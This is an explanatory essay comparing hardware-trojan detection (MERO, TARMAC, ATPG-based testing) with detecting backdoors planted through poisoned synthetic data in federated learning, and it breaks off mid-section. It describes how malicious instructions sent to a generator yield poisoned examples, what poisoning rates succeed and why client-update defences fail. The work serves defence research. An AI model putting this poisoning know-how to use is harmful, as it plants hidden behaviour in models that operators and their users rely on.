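# Can hardware-trojan detection methods find backdoors in synthetic training data?

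## Chips built from bought-in designs and models trained on bought-in data

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to an electronic circuit. Someone who can reach the circuit before it enters service adds, removes or alters a few of its parts, and the finished device may then, for example, leak a secret key, produce a wrong result or wear out early. Engineers have worked on ways to find such changes since the 2000s. More recently, a similar problem has appeared in machine learning, where some operators train their models partly on examples generated by another company's model. Altered examples among them can teach the new model a hidden response. Chip buyers and data buyers must both judge whether a complicated product they did not see made is safe to build into something larger.

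### How a chip comes together

A system-on-chip puts the functions that used to occupy a whole circuit board onto one piece of silicon. A developer can hardly design every block of it in-house, and so buys some of them, according to Xiao, Forte and colleagues in *Hardware Trojans* (2016), whose reasoning Tehranipoor repeats in a university lecture, *Hardware Trojan* (2021). *SENTAUR* (2024), a paper on using a language model to generate trojans for testing defences, also cites tight deadlines and limited resources as reasons to buy. The industry term for a circuit design that an outside supplier sells and the buyer builds into a larger chip is third-party IP (for "intellectual property").

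*Can SOLARBURST go silicon?* (Hashmat, Li and Torres-Arias, 2026) describes how a chip is designed and made. The designers first specify what the chip must do and which blocks it will use, including bought ones. They then describe the circuit in a hardware language such as Verilog, or have a program generate the description from ordinary code. A synthesis tool turns this description into a netlist, which lists the gates and the wires between them. Other tools add test circuitry, place the gates, route the wires and check the timing. The designers end up with a layout file, which gives the geometry of the transistors and their connections, and a factory makes the chip from it.

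A trojan can enter at several points along this route. The supplier can put one into the block it sells. A design tool can insert one while translating the circuit, if an attacker has tampered with the tool or with software it depends on. Hashmat and colleagues derived 717 possible attacks on chip design through its software, not all of them trojans, and rated 60 as highly feasible. Most design houses own no advanced factory, as *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains, and send their layouts to outside foundries, where a dishonest process engineer could also replace or alter parts of the circuit.

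Sources differ on how many ways a chip can be compromised. Xiao and colleagues label the supplier, the chip developer and the factory each as trusted or untrusted, which gives eight combinations, seven of which include at least one untrusted party. *Ten years of hardware Trojans* (Xue, Gu and colleagues, 2020) also covers testing and distribution. In August 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published a catalogue of threats to custom chips that lists 18 categories of compromise, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*.

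Of these routes, the supplier's is the one that resembles buying synthetic data, because the buyer has no golden reference, a copy known to be clean against which to compare the suspect item. A design house that suspects its factory can compare the chips with the layout it sent. For a suspect tool, NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a guide to securing programmable chips, lists the option of having an independent party repeat the work with a separately bought copy and compare the two results. A buyer of third-party IP can at best use the specification as a substitute reference, as Tehranipoor notes.

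The routine checks inside the design flow do not help much either. An equivalence check compares the netlist with the description it was generated from, so it does not detect a trojan that was already in the description and is therefore in both. An operator who orders synthetic data also has no reference to compare it with, because they ordered it to make up for a lack of data.

### A trojan with three inputs

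*MERO*, a 2009 paper on trojan testing by Chakraborty, Wolff and colleagues, gives a small example. An attacker adds a few gates to a circuit. The gates read three points, a, b and c, and change the value on another wire, S, only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. That condition is the trigger. The payload is what the hidden logic does when the condition holds, in this case corrupting S. Under the other seven combinations of a, b and c, the altered circuit behaves exactly like the original.

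The signals a, b and c lie inside the chip, so an engineer can't set them directly and try all eight combinations, but can only control them indirectly by applying test vectors (sets of input values) to the pins. An attacker will also prefer rare nodes, points that seldom take one of their two values. Suppose each of the three required values occurs in one random vector out of a hundred, independently of the others. The trigger then occurs once in a million vectors on average, and a run of ten thousand will miss it about 99 times in 100. Even if a vector activates the trigger, the trojan may go unnoticed, because the wrong value on S must pass through later gates to an output before anyone can see it.

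Testing every possible input is also impractical. Tehranipoor calculates that an adder with 64 input bits and a carry bit would take 317 years to test at 100 million vectors per second. That figure rounds the number of combinations down to 10^18. The true number, 2^65, is about 37 times larger, so testing would take some 11,700 years.

Ordinary chip testing also has a different purpose from trojan detection. Factories test for manufacturing defects, such as a wire that never changes its value, and they know where to look because they know which wires the design contains. Design teams look for bugs, which are departures from the specification. A trojan adds behavior that the specification doesn't describe, so a chip can meet its whole specification and still contain one, and testers can't use the specification to work out what the added behavior might be.

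### One round of federated learning

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without pooling their data. The participants, called clients, might be hospitals that are not allowed to share patient records, or the phones of millions of users. In each round, a server sends the current model to some or all of the clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and returns the changed parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The server merges these, in the simplest case by averaging, and sends out the merged model in the next round. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, simulate this with, for example, 100 clients, of which the server selects ten in each of 50 rounds.

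This arrangement deliberately leaves the server with no examples of its own, which is also a handicap. A suitable public dataset may not exist, so the server can instead ask a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as GPT-4 or an image generator) for synthetic data, meaning generated examples that resemble what the clients probably hold. *Synthetic Data Aided Federated Learning Using Foundation Models* (2024) points out that such generators are now easy to access. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the server obtains 10,000 labelled images or texts this way for each task and puts them to two uses.

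One use of the synthetic data is to initialize the model. Training from random parameters is slow, particularly when each client has little data or when the clients' data differ a lot. The server therefore trains a first version on the synthetic examples and sends it to the clients, which then only need to adjust it. Work outside federated learning had already given some reason to expect a benefit. *Federated Generative Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) cites work in which generated images improved the pretraining of image classifiers.

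The other use is distillation. Clients may run models of different shapes, say with different numbers of layers, so their parameters can't be averaged. Their outputs still can be if all the models see the same inputs, so the server runs the clients' models on each synthetic example, averages their answers, and trains its own model (the "student") to match those averages. The shared examples let knowledge pass between clients without moving any private records.

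The student does not learn from the clients' answers alone. For each example, Li and colleagues have the server minimise a weighted sum of two errors, which in their default setting comes to

loss = α × (error against the supplied label) + (1 − α) × (distance from the clients' average answer),

with α = 0.2. The label that came with the synthetic example thus carries a weight of one fifth, and it does so again in every round, because the server keeps using the same dataset. A bad example therefore gets many chances to do its work.

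*Foundational Models and Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, describes a scheme in which the server trains its own generator from the clients' models instead of buying examples from outside. Because this scheme has no outside supplier, it no longer resembles the use of third-party IP in chips.

### Backdoors and poisoned examples

A backdoor is a learned link between a trigger and an output that an attacker chose, in a model that otherwise behaves normally. The trigger is a pattern in the input, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture or an odd sentence in a text. A backdoored classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes still recognises ships, dogs and lorries as well as ever, but it assigns any picture with the mark to the attacker's class. Measuring its accuracy on ordinary photographs will not reveal the backdoor, for the same reason that ordinary vectors miss the three-input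 trojan.

Models acquire backdoors from poisoned examples, which are training examples that someone has altered to plant a backdoor. A typical one is a picture of a dog with a mark added and the label changed to "ship". A model trained on enough of these, mixed in with many unaltered examples, learns to associate the mark with "ship" while also learning what the unaltered examples teach.

In the older attack on federated learning, the attacker controls some of the clients and sends harmful updates from them, so defenders learned to look for updates that stand out from the rest. Poisoned synthetic data enters at the server, before any client has done anything. Li and colleagues found that it spread a backdoor to client models even though the clients trained on clean data.

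The company behind the foundation model may be honest in such a case. The attacker Li and colleagues describe inserts a malicious instruction into the server's request to the model and does not touch the model itself. Similarly, the NSA counts a bought chip design as compromised whether the attacker reached it at the vendor's premises, in transit or in the buyer's own design centre. "Supplier" is therefore best understood as everything upstream of the point where the buyer opens the delivery.

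### What the buyer receives and can check

For third-party IP, the NSA tells buyers to use authorised vendors and accept only readable source code. It also tells them to compare the file's cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, with the one the vendor signed, and then examine the code for malicious functions. Advice for buyers of data is newer and vaguer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), backed by cyber security agencies of eight countries, gained guidance on how to quarantine and test AI data before use only in its March 2026 revision. The New Zealand edition, from NCSC-NZ, recommends automated scans for poisoning but does not specify what they should look for. The agencies also advise preferring real data to generated data to avoid bias, but this is little help when a server has no real data.

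A matching hash proves that a bought-in chip design or dataset is the file the supplier published, but it cannot reveal changes made before publication. NCSC-NZ warns about this limit for datasets.

| | Third-party IP | Synthetic training data |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Design vendor | Provider of the foundation model, or anyone who can alter the request to it |
| Delivered item | Circuit design, as source code or netlist | Labelled images or texts |
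| Hidden part | Extra logic that contains both trigger and payload | Poisoned examples, from which a model learns the backdoor during training |
| Buyer's tests | Signed hash, code review, simulation against the specification | Hash and record of origin, quarantine, automated scans, accuracy of the trained model |

The most awkward difference is in the "hidden part" row. A trojan is complete on delivery because the gates that will do the harm are already in the file, however well the attacker has concealed them. A poisoned dataset contains only examples and no mechanism, and the backdoor forms only when the server trains a model on them. It is therefore not obvious whether an inspector should examine the model that generated the data, the dataset, or the model that the server trains on it.

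An inspector can feed inputs to the generating model and check its outputs, much as an engineer applies test vectors to a chip. But the inspector usually has access to the model only through an interface and cannot examine its internals. If the malicious instruction was in the request for data, the model itself may also contain nothing to find, and another customer of the same provider would receive clean data. The inspector can read every example in the dataset, but a dataset produces no outputs to test and draws no power to measure.

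The trained model is most like a chip, because it computes and the server has all its parameters. But the inspector must train it first, and finding a backdoor in it does not by itself reveal which examples caused it. A chip method might well suit one of these objects and be meaningless for the others.

An inspector receives a delivery of synthetic data, has no copy known to be clean, and does not know what would trigger a backdoor. Which published methods for finding hardware trojans can the inspector apply to the generating model, the dataset or the model trained on it, and how reliably do they distinguish a poisoned delivery from a clean one?

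## How poisoned synthetic data has been shown to backdoor federated learning

Nearly all the experimental evidence that poisoned synthetic data can backdoor federated learning comes from three papers by Xi Li, Chen Wu, Jiaqi Wang and their colleagues. *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a workshop paper, used the poisoned data only to train the model that clients start from. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) studied clients whose models differ in architecture, and used the data for distillation as well. *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, the fullest of the three, appeared at the neural-network conference IJCNN in 2025.

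### From the generator to every client

The attack starts with a compromised generator. In the two 2023 papers, the server obtains a language model that already contains the attacker's hidden instructions, although the experiments used GPT-4, which cannot be downloaded. In the IJCNN paper, the instructions are sent with the server's request. Neither method requires the attacker to retrain the generator.

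The delivered synthetic data then contains some poisoned examples among many good ones. The server trains its first model on all of it and sends this model to the clients, so every client receives the backdoor.

The clients then train on their own clean data, which tends to weaken the backdoor because nothing in that data reinforces it. Distillation then strengthens it again. The clients' models all started with the same backdoor, so their average prediction on a triggered example matches its false label, and both terms of the server model's loss push it toward that label.

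In the paper on mixed architectures, the server sends the dataset itself to the clients, and each client trains on it before training on its private data. A client in such a scheme could inspect the dataset too.

The attacker acts only once, before training begins, whereas the classic client-side attack needs harmful updates over many rounds.

### What the experiments measured

Li and colleagues ran the IJCNN experiments on three standard datasets: CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in a hundred classes) and AG-News (news items on four topics). For each dataset, GPT-4 or the image generator DALL-E produced 10,000 synthetic examples, divided equally among the classes. The clients' private data came from the real datasets. The image classifier was ResNet-18 and the text classifier was DistilBERT, both small networks by current standards.

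The attack poisoned 20% of the examples in each non-target class and none of those in the target class, so the poisoned share of the whole delivery was a little lower than 20%. Of the 10,000 examples delivered for each dataset, about 1,800 were poisoned for CIFAR-10, 1,980 for CIFAR-100 and 1,500 for AG-News.

Li and colleagues ran some experiments with many clients, where the server picked a fraction of them each round, and others with a few clients that all took part in every round. They also spread the classes either evenly across clients or so unevenly that a client might hold pictures of only a few classes.

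For comparison, they also strengthened the classic client-side attack by putting triggered examples into the server's distillation data and amplifying the malicious client's updates by 300%. The table gives the attack success rate on images, averaged over the clients' models, when all clients use the same architecture.

| Dataset and clients | Spread of classes | No attack | Client-side attack | Poisoned synthetic data |
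|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | even | 3.87% | 3.96% | 96.36% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | uneven | 7.63% | 8.08% | 93.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | even | 1.96% | 40.58% | 93.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | uneven | 11.25% | 29.44% | 92.13% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | even | 0.52% | 7.28% | 89.58% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 clients | uneven | 0.53% | 2.65% | 81.64% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 clients | even | 0.33% | 63.87% | 87.31% |
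| CIFAR-100, 5 clients | uneven | 0.41% | 19.60% | 83.37% |

The "no attack" column is above zero because an imperfect classifier puts some triggered pictures in the target class by mistake. With 100 clients, the client-side attack's success rate was almost no higher than that. The server picks ten clients per round, so a single malicious client takes part in about five of the 50 rounds, and the honest updates outweigh its contribution. The attack through poisoned synthetic data does not depend on which clients take part, and its success rate hardly changed with the number of clients.

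The largest loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures was 2.4 percentage points, from 66.28% to 63.92%, in the CIFAR-10 setting with 100 clients and evenly spread classes. When Li and colleagues gave the clients different architectures, the poisoned data still succeeded on 85% to 96% of triggered pictures, while the client-side attack never exceeded 34%. The poisoned data had a lower success rate on news items, between 71% and 79%.

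The results in the 2023 papers are less uniform. In the one on mixed architectures, Li and colleagues report a success rate of only 19.82% for news items spread unevenly over five clients, compared with 41.85% for the client-side attack. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, their attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, but it also lowered accuracy by about five points, which a careful operator might notice.

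In the workshop paper, the client-side attack was at least as strong as poisoned data on text when only ten clients took part, with both above 95%. The advantage of poisoned synthetic data is therefore clearest when there are many clients and an attacker can control only a few. The "no attack" figure also matters, because on film reviews with two possible labels, a clean model put up to 42% of the triggered reviews in the target class.

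### Poison at the start, poison in every round

Li and colleagues tested whether it is enough to clean the synthetic data for only one of its two uses, the starting model or distillation. Using CIFAR-10 with ten clients and evenly spread classes, they replaced the poisoned dataset with a clean version at one stage and left it in place at the other.

When only the starting model was poisoned, the attack worked well in the early rounds, but its success rate gradually fell to about 10% as the clients' training on clean data made the models forget most of the backdoor. When only distillation was poisoned, the models started clean, and the attack took about 40 rounds to reach the success rate of over 80% that the full attack held throughout. Mixed architectures gave similar results.

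The backdoor can also persist, as it did in the workshop paper. There the server used the poisoned data only once, for the starting model, and then only averaged the clients' updates. After 50 rounds, the backdoor still worked on 94% to almost 100% of triggered texts and on 74% to 79% of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures.

The gap may be partly due to the server in the ablation, which kept distilling on clean synthetic examples and so gave the model more correct training every round. The workshop server did not do this. The workshop clients also trained for three local iterations per round, compared with five for the later clients. An operator who buys synthetic data only for the starting model can't count on the backdoor fading.

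Li and colleagues also varied how much weight the server gives the supplied labels relative to the clients' average answer. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 65% when the weight on the labels rose above 0.6, although the poisoned examples' labels are false and more weight on them would be expected to help the attacker. This suggests that the clients' agreement with each other contributes more to the backdoor than the false labels do, at least once training is under way. Changing the balance between local training and distillation had little effect, and the success rate stayed above 80%.

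### How much poison it takes

A rate of 20% per class is high, but the attack can also work at lower rates. In the IJCNN paper, Li and colleagues tried rates from 1% to 20% of each non-target class on CIFAR-10. The attack passed 80% success once the rate exceeded 10%, which is about 900 pictures in a delivery of 10,000. The paper on mixed architectures reports about 75% success at a rate of 5%, or about 450 pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed roughly the same at every rate in both papers, so an inspector can't use it to estimate how much of a delivery is poisoned.

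The workshop paper gives its poisoning rate as 20% in the main text, but as 10% of all examples in the appendix's specification. The two rates can be equivalent for film reviews, because 10% of all reviews is 20% of the one non-target class. They don't match for news items, which have three non-target classes out of four.

Using less of the synthetic dataset does not help much either. In the mixed-architecture paper, the server distilled on a random portion of the dataset in each round, ranging from a fifth to all of it. Using only a fifth reduced the attack's success rate by no more than 12%. None of these experiments establishes how little poisoned data an attack needs, and Li and colleagues cite an attack on language models that needed very few malicious instructions.

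### Why the existing defences fail

Most defences in federated learning look for client updates that differ from the rest. Bi and Li (2024), in *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, explain that this fails against poisoned synthetic data because the clients are honest and their updates resemble one another.

A chip buyer would be in the same position if they compared a thousand chips made from the same purchased design. If the trojan is in the design, every chip contains it, so comparing them would not reveal it.

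Bi and Li also argue that defences from elsewhere in machine learning can be hard to use here. Many need clean, real examples, which the server lacks by design, and others take too long to repeat in every round.

Li and colleagues tested seven existing defences in 16 image settings, and four of those defences in four text settings. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 82% to 96% of the time in the image settings and 71% to 79% of the time in the text settings. The table shows how much of the attack survived each defence.

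| Defence | What it does | Attack success left, images | Accuracy lost, images (points) | Attack success left, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm thresholding | Limits the size of each client's update | 46–96% | 0.7–12.9 | 67–79% |
| Differential privacy | Limits the size and adds random noise | 44–96% | 3.6–18.5 | 39–51% |
| Krum | Keeps only the update it rates most reliable | 79–96% | 0.1–44.4 | 64–76% |
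| ClipCluster | Filters out suspicious updates | 80–96% | 0.1–14.7 | not tested |
| SignGuard | Filters out suspicious updates | 81–96% | 0–0.8 | not tested |
| RFOUT | Filters out suspicious updates | 65–96% | 0–4.2 | not tested |
| Pruning | Removes units that are least active on clean data, after training | 62–87% | 0.2–2.9 | 38–71% |

SignGuard and RFOUT had almost no effect, good or bad, as expected of filters that find nothing to remove. Krum did some harm because it keeps only one client's update, and when each client holds only a few classes, that client's model performs poorly on the others. Li and colleagues write that they tuned the defences to keep the loss of accuracy within 10%, but several of the losses they report for Krum and differential privacy are well above that.

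The paper describes pruning as the most effective of the seven defenses. Unlike the others, pruning works on the finished model, after the server has stopped distilling, and uses the clients' clean data to decide which units to remove. It still left the attack's success rate above 60% in 19 of the 20 settings. In the remaining setting, where news items were spread evenly over clients with identical architectures, the rate dropped to 37.81%.

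The ranking of defenses is also less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. Pruning left the lowest attack success rate in seven of the eight CIFAR-10 settings, but in none of the eight CIFAR-100 settings and only one of the four text settings. In the others, norm thresholding or differential privacy did better. With five clients and uneven CIFAR-100 data, norm thresholding reduced attack success from 83% to 46% while lowering accuracy by less than four points. The best argument for pruning is that it consistently reduces accuracy only slightly. One of the pruning results is worth checking, because the same pair of figures, identical to the second decimal, appears for two different numbers of clients.

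None of the seven defences examines the synthetic dataset before training. Six process the clients' updates and one edits the finished model, although the poisoned examples are on the server throughout. At the rates in these experiments, they are not rare. An inspector who drew 50 pictures at random from the CIFAR-10 delivery would expect nine altered ones, and would draw none about once in 20,000 attempts. Recognising them is harder, since a wrong label may look like an ordinary generator error and a trigger may be small. But the experiments show only that defences against malicious clients fail to stop poisoned data, not that the data would have passed inspection.

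### Later work, and a cleaner kind of poison

No other group appears to have repeated the federated experiments, with either the original generators or newer ones. *Federated Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, repeats the finding that existing defences have limited effect but does not test it. Bi and Li propose limiting a model's internal activations as a defence, and report attack success of 82% to 96% without any defence. Their paper is not an independent replication, because Xi Li is also an author of the original paper and both papers give the same figures for the seven older defences.

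Research from 2025 and 2026 addresses the more general question of whether poison survives passage through a generator. In language models, it often does not. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, poisoned an eight-billion-parameter model by standard methods and had it answer ordinary requests. Almost none of the poison appeared in the answers. They put the share below 0.1%, though a few of their detailed results are higher, up to 1.1%.

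A backdoored model misbehaves when the trigger or the poisoned topic comes up, which rarely happens in ordinary requests. In the collections of requests that Liang and colleagues examined, at most 0.24% concerned the poisoned topics. They then designed an attack to spread through generated text, and it raised the poisoned share above 50% in most of their backdoor tests.

This is consistent with the attack by Li and colleagues, in which the attacker directly instructs the generator to include poisoned examples in the data it delivers. But it implies that a backdoored generator produces poisoned data only if the attacker targeted the data.

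Image generators pass poison on more readily. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models, the usual type of image generator, on pictures in which one class carried a trigger. The models reproduced the trigger in new, correctly labeled pictures of that class. Lu and colleagues mixed the output with an equal amount of real CIFAR-10 data, so that 5% of the combined training set was poisoned. The trigger worked on the resulting classifiers 63% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on its type. These classifiers were also slightly more accurate on ordinary pictures than one trained on real data alone, so a buyer who tested only the synthetic data's usefulness would not have detected the poison.

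Faint, detailed triggers survived less well than simple ones because generators tend to smooth away faint details. Adapting the public model Stable Diffusion by ordinary means gave a success rate of only 2.5%. With special training methods, Lu and colleagues reached 46.5% with the same kind of trigger and 63.7% with a simpler one.

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, built generators that insert poisoned pictures into one class at a limited rate, without any action by the attacker at the time of use. Classifiers trained only on their output misclassified 80% to 100% of triggered pictures in most tests with a standard sampling procedure. When the poisoned pictures had correct labels, the rate ranged from 96% on CIFAR-10 to 28% on German traffic signs. A faster sampling procedure weakened most of the attacks.

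In one of their experiments, on North American traffic signs, the generator altered 2.7% of the pictures in one of 40 classes, and the attack succeeded every time. At that rate, a delivery of 40,000 pictures would contain roughly 27 altered ones, and a spot check of 50 random pictures would miss all of them about 97% of the time.

An attacker can also poison synthetic data after an honest supplier has finished making it. *Dark Distillation* (2025) describes an attack on distilled datasets, which are small synthetic sets that condense a large real one. The attacker intercepts a distilled dataset on its way to users, adds a backdoor without seeing the original data, and passes it on. In this case, users could detect the change by checking the file against the supplier's signed hash.

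Lu and Aiken, each with colleagues, used correctly labelled examples, which remove the easiest clue in the federated experiments, a picture that plainly does not match its label. Both groups tested defences, but again not on the delivery. Lu and colleagues tested two methods that examine or repair the trained classifier, and neither stopped the attack. Aiken and colleagues tested one that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the generator. They left out the two that come closest to screening a delivery, which look for suspicious similarity among a generator's outputs, arguing that their poisoned pictures vary too much for such a check to work.

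## Testing a chip under rare conditions

Nobody in the federated experiments screened the synthetic data before training on it, but chip engineers do screen what they receive. One family of screening methods, logic testing, needs only the chip's ordinary inputs and outputs. The engineer applies test vectors, compares the outputs with the correct ones and investigates any difference. Choosing the vectors is the hard part, because a trigger built from rare nodes almost never fires by chance.

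There are too many possible trojans to write a test vector for each one. Chakraborty and colleagues considered c880, a benchmark circuit with only 451 gates, and triggers built from at most four points in it. There are about 10^9 such triggers, and about 10^11 trojans once the choice of a payload wire is included. Lyu and Mishra (2021), in *Scalable Activation of Rare Triggers in Hardware Trojans*, put the number of triggers alone at 10^11, but 10^9 fits better, since there are 1.7 billion ways to pick four gates out of 451. A circuit with ten times as many gates has roughly ten thousand times as many possible triggers.

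### How MERO builds a test set

Chakraborty and colleagues therefore developed MERO ("multiple excitation of rare occurrence"), a method for finding vectors that would probably activate an unknown trojan. It relies on the attacker having picked rare nodes. If the test vectors drive every rare node to its rare value many times, in different combinations with other nodes, some vector will probably drive all the attacker's nodes to their rare values at once.

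The first step is to find the rare nodes. A program simulates the circuit on 100,000 random vectors and records how often each node is 0 or 1. A node counts as rare if it takes one of its values less often than a chosen threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues mostly used a high threshold of 20%, so on average 724 of the 2,857 nodes in their benchmark circuits qualified.

The program then counts how many rare nodes each random vector brings to their rare values, and sorts the vectors from the highest count to the lowest. It takes the top vector, flips its bits one at a time, simulates the circuit again after each flip, and keeps the flip if it brings more rare nodes to their rare values. Nodes that have already reached their quota of N occurrences no longer count. The program adds the altered vector to the test set if it raises the tally of at least one rare node, and moves on to the next vector.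 It stops when every rare node has reached N or the random vectors run out.

In the earlier example, the trojan fires when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 1. The program has no information linking these three nodes. It only ensures that each one takes its trigger value at least N times, so the tester relies on all three values sometimes occurring at once.

Chakraborty and colleagues estimated the quality of a test set by sampling, because nobody can list all the trojans. They drew 100,000 random trojans for each circuit (10,000 for the three largest), each with a trigger made of rare nodes and one random payload wire, and used a commercial test tool to discard those whose trigger no input could fire. They simulated the test set on the rest. Trigger coverage is the share of these trojans whose trigger fires at least once. Trojan coverage is the share whose trigger fires and whose error also reaches a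 point the tester can observe.

### How often a trigger will fire

Suppose a trigger needs q nodes to take their rare values at once, and these values have probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pq. In T random vectors, the first node takes its rare value about T × p1 times. For that to happen N times, T must be at least N/p1, so we can write T = c·N/p1, where c is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. If the nodes are independent, all q rare values coincide with probability p1·p2·…·pq. Multiplying this by T cancels p1 and gives the expected number of times the trigger fires:

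S = c·N·p2·p3·…·pq

If c = 1, N = 1000 and every node has a probability of 0.2, a trigger with two nodes fires 200 times on average and one with four nodes fires 8 times. With ten nodes the average is about 0.0005, so a tester would need about 2,000 such test sets, on average, to see the trigger fire once.

The formula favours the attacker because each additional node divides the expected number of activations by five in this example, while the tester can only raise it in proportion to N. The tester would need an N of about two million to expect one activation of the ten-node trigger. An attacker who uses rarer nodes needs fewer of them, because four nodes with a probability of 0.01 each already reduce the expected number to 0.001.

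In real circuits, nodes that share inputs are not independent, so their rare values may coincide more or less often than the formula predicts. MERO's vectors are also not random, because the program selected and altered them to hit many rare nodes at once. Chakraborty and colleagues varied N in two circuits and found that coverage stopped improving at around N = 200, though they used N = 1000 for most experiments.

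### Activated but not detected

The table gives the average coverage over eight benchmark circuits. The standard fault tests are the kind that factories use to find manufacturing defects.

| Test set | Trigger coverage, 2 nodes | Trojan coverage, 2 nodes | Trigger coverage, 4 nodes | Trojan coverage, 4 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fault tests | 74.56% | 58.14% | 19.69% | 13.37% |
| 100,000 random vectors | 98.84% | 88.15% | 88.73% | 72.30% |
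| MERO | 99.39% | 93.99% | 93.50% | 82.78% |

MERO does far better than the fault tests, as expected, because those tests are designed for defects on single wires, which can be detected without several rare values occurring at once. Its lead over random vectors is smaller. For four-node triggers, most of the difference in average trigger coverage comes from one circuit, s15850, where coverage was 48% with random vectors and 80% with MERO. Random vectors activated more trojans than MERO on two of the eight circuits.

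The bigger gain is a shorter test. MERO needed 14,534 vectors on average, 85% fewer than the 100,000 random ones. Generating them took about 13.5 hours per circuit on a workstation of the time, but a factory only has to do this once because it applies the same test set to every chip.

In the four-node experiments, more than one in ten trojans fired undetected because later gates stopped the error before it reached an output. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 0 whenever one of its inputs is 0, regardless of the other. If the test vector that fires the trigger also blocks every path from the payload in this way, the chip gives the correct answer and the test misses the trojan.

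MERO selects test vectors only by the rare values they produce, not by whether an error could reach an output. Chakraborty and colleagues tried two remedies on c432, a small benchmark circuit. When they counted the nodes a tester could observe as well as the rare values, trojan coverage rose by 6.5%. Adding five observation points raised it by about 4% but requires changing the design.

Some trojans contain a counter and act only after their trigger condition has occurred several times. MERO's repetition of each rare value helps to trigger them. Chakraborty and colleagues tested such trojans with two trigger nodes on three larger circuits. When the counter had 32 states, MERO still achieved 92.57% trigger coverage, compared with 82.32% for random vectors.

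### Searching for combinations

MERO does much worse when trojans are harder to trigger. Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues, including one of MERO's inventors, first showed this in *Improved Test Pattern Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection*. They tested MERO on eight circuits, using trojans whose complete trigger had a probability below one in a million. Trigger coverage ranged from 76% on the easiest circuit down to 21%, and trojan coverage fell as low as 14%.

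One problem is that flipping one bit at a time explores few vectors. Saha and colleagues instead used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of vectors, swaps pieces between the better ones and occasionally flips a bit at random. A vector scores higher for activating many rare nodes and for firing a sampled trigger that no earlier vector has fired. For the triggers that still had not fired, typically 5% to 10% of the sample, they used a satisfiability solver, a program that takes a set of logical conditions and either finds input values that meet them all or establishes that none exist.

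They also dealt with errors that never reach an output. For each trigger, a simulator checks whether a wrong value on each possible payload wire would reach an output under the same vector. The procedure then drops vectors that expose no payload. With about as many vectors as MERO, it activated 57% to 96% of the trojans and exposed 38% to 86%. On c3540, MERO had fired 55% of the triggers but exposed only 24% of the trojans, while the new test set exposed 60%.

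Lyu and Mishra identified a more basic weakness. In most of their circuits, MERO brought the less rare of the rare nodes to their rare values far more than 1,000 times, but hardly ever did so for the rarest, because it starts flipping bits from random vectors that seldom come close to activating those nodes. Even in c5315, a circuit with about 2,300 gates where every rare node reached the quota of 1,000, the test set activated only 50.6% of eight-node triggers.

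The paper's own method, TARMAC, looks for single test vectors that set as many rare nodes as possible to their rare values at once. Each such vector activates every trigger an attacker could build from those nodes. A vector that covers 20 rare nodes activates all 4,845 four-node triggers that can be built from them.

To find these vectors, Lyu and Mishra draw a graph with a point for each rare node, and join two points if some input produces both rare values. The nodes of any workable trigger must all be joined to one another, forming what mathematicians call a clique, but not every clique is a workable trigger. In an example with four rare nodes, A, B, C and D, some input produces both rare values for each pair among A, B and D, but no input produces all three. A solver therefore has to check whole groups, not just pairs. In this example, one vector for A, B and C, one for A and D, and one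 for B and D together fire every possible trigger.

Lyu and Mishra prove that this holds generally. The shortest test set that fires every possible trigger has one vector for each group to which no other compatible node can be added. Large circuits contain far too many such groups to list, so TARMAC samples them. It starts with a random rare node and tries the others in random order, keeping each one that the solver finds compatible with those already chosen. When no candidates remain, the solver supplies a vector for the group, and TARMAC starts again. Sampling doesn't guarantee that every trigger fires, but it usually works well because a short trigger tends to belong to many large groups, and TARMAC needs to sample only one of them.

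In tests on 1,000 random eight-node triggers in each of nine circuits, with equally long test sets, MERO activated 30.7% of the triggers on average and TARMAC activated 93.1%. The gap was widest on the two largest designs. On a memory controller, MERO activated none of the triggers and TARMAC 98.6%. On a small MIPS processor, MERO activated 0.2% and TARMAC 95.6%. Each node in those triggers took its rare value less than 0.5% of the time. With N = 1000 and c = 1, the formula above gives an expected number of activations below 10^-13, so MERO's failure there is unsurprising.

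TARMAC slows down as the number of rare nodes grows, because building the graph and solving the conditions take longer. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra use the industry's fault-testing tools for both steps. To expose a wire that is stuck at 0, a vector must try to set the wire to 1. They therefore describe each rare value as a fault in which the wire is stuck at the opposite value, and the tool returns a vector that produces the rare value. They rerun the tool, excluding the vectors already found, to obtain N different ones, even for nodes that MERO never reaches. They also cover rare branches, which are conditions in the source code that seldom hold, such as an eight-bit key equal to 255.

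### Learning which vectors to choose

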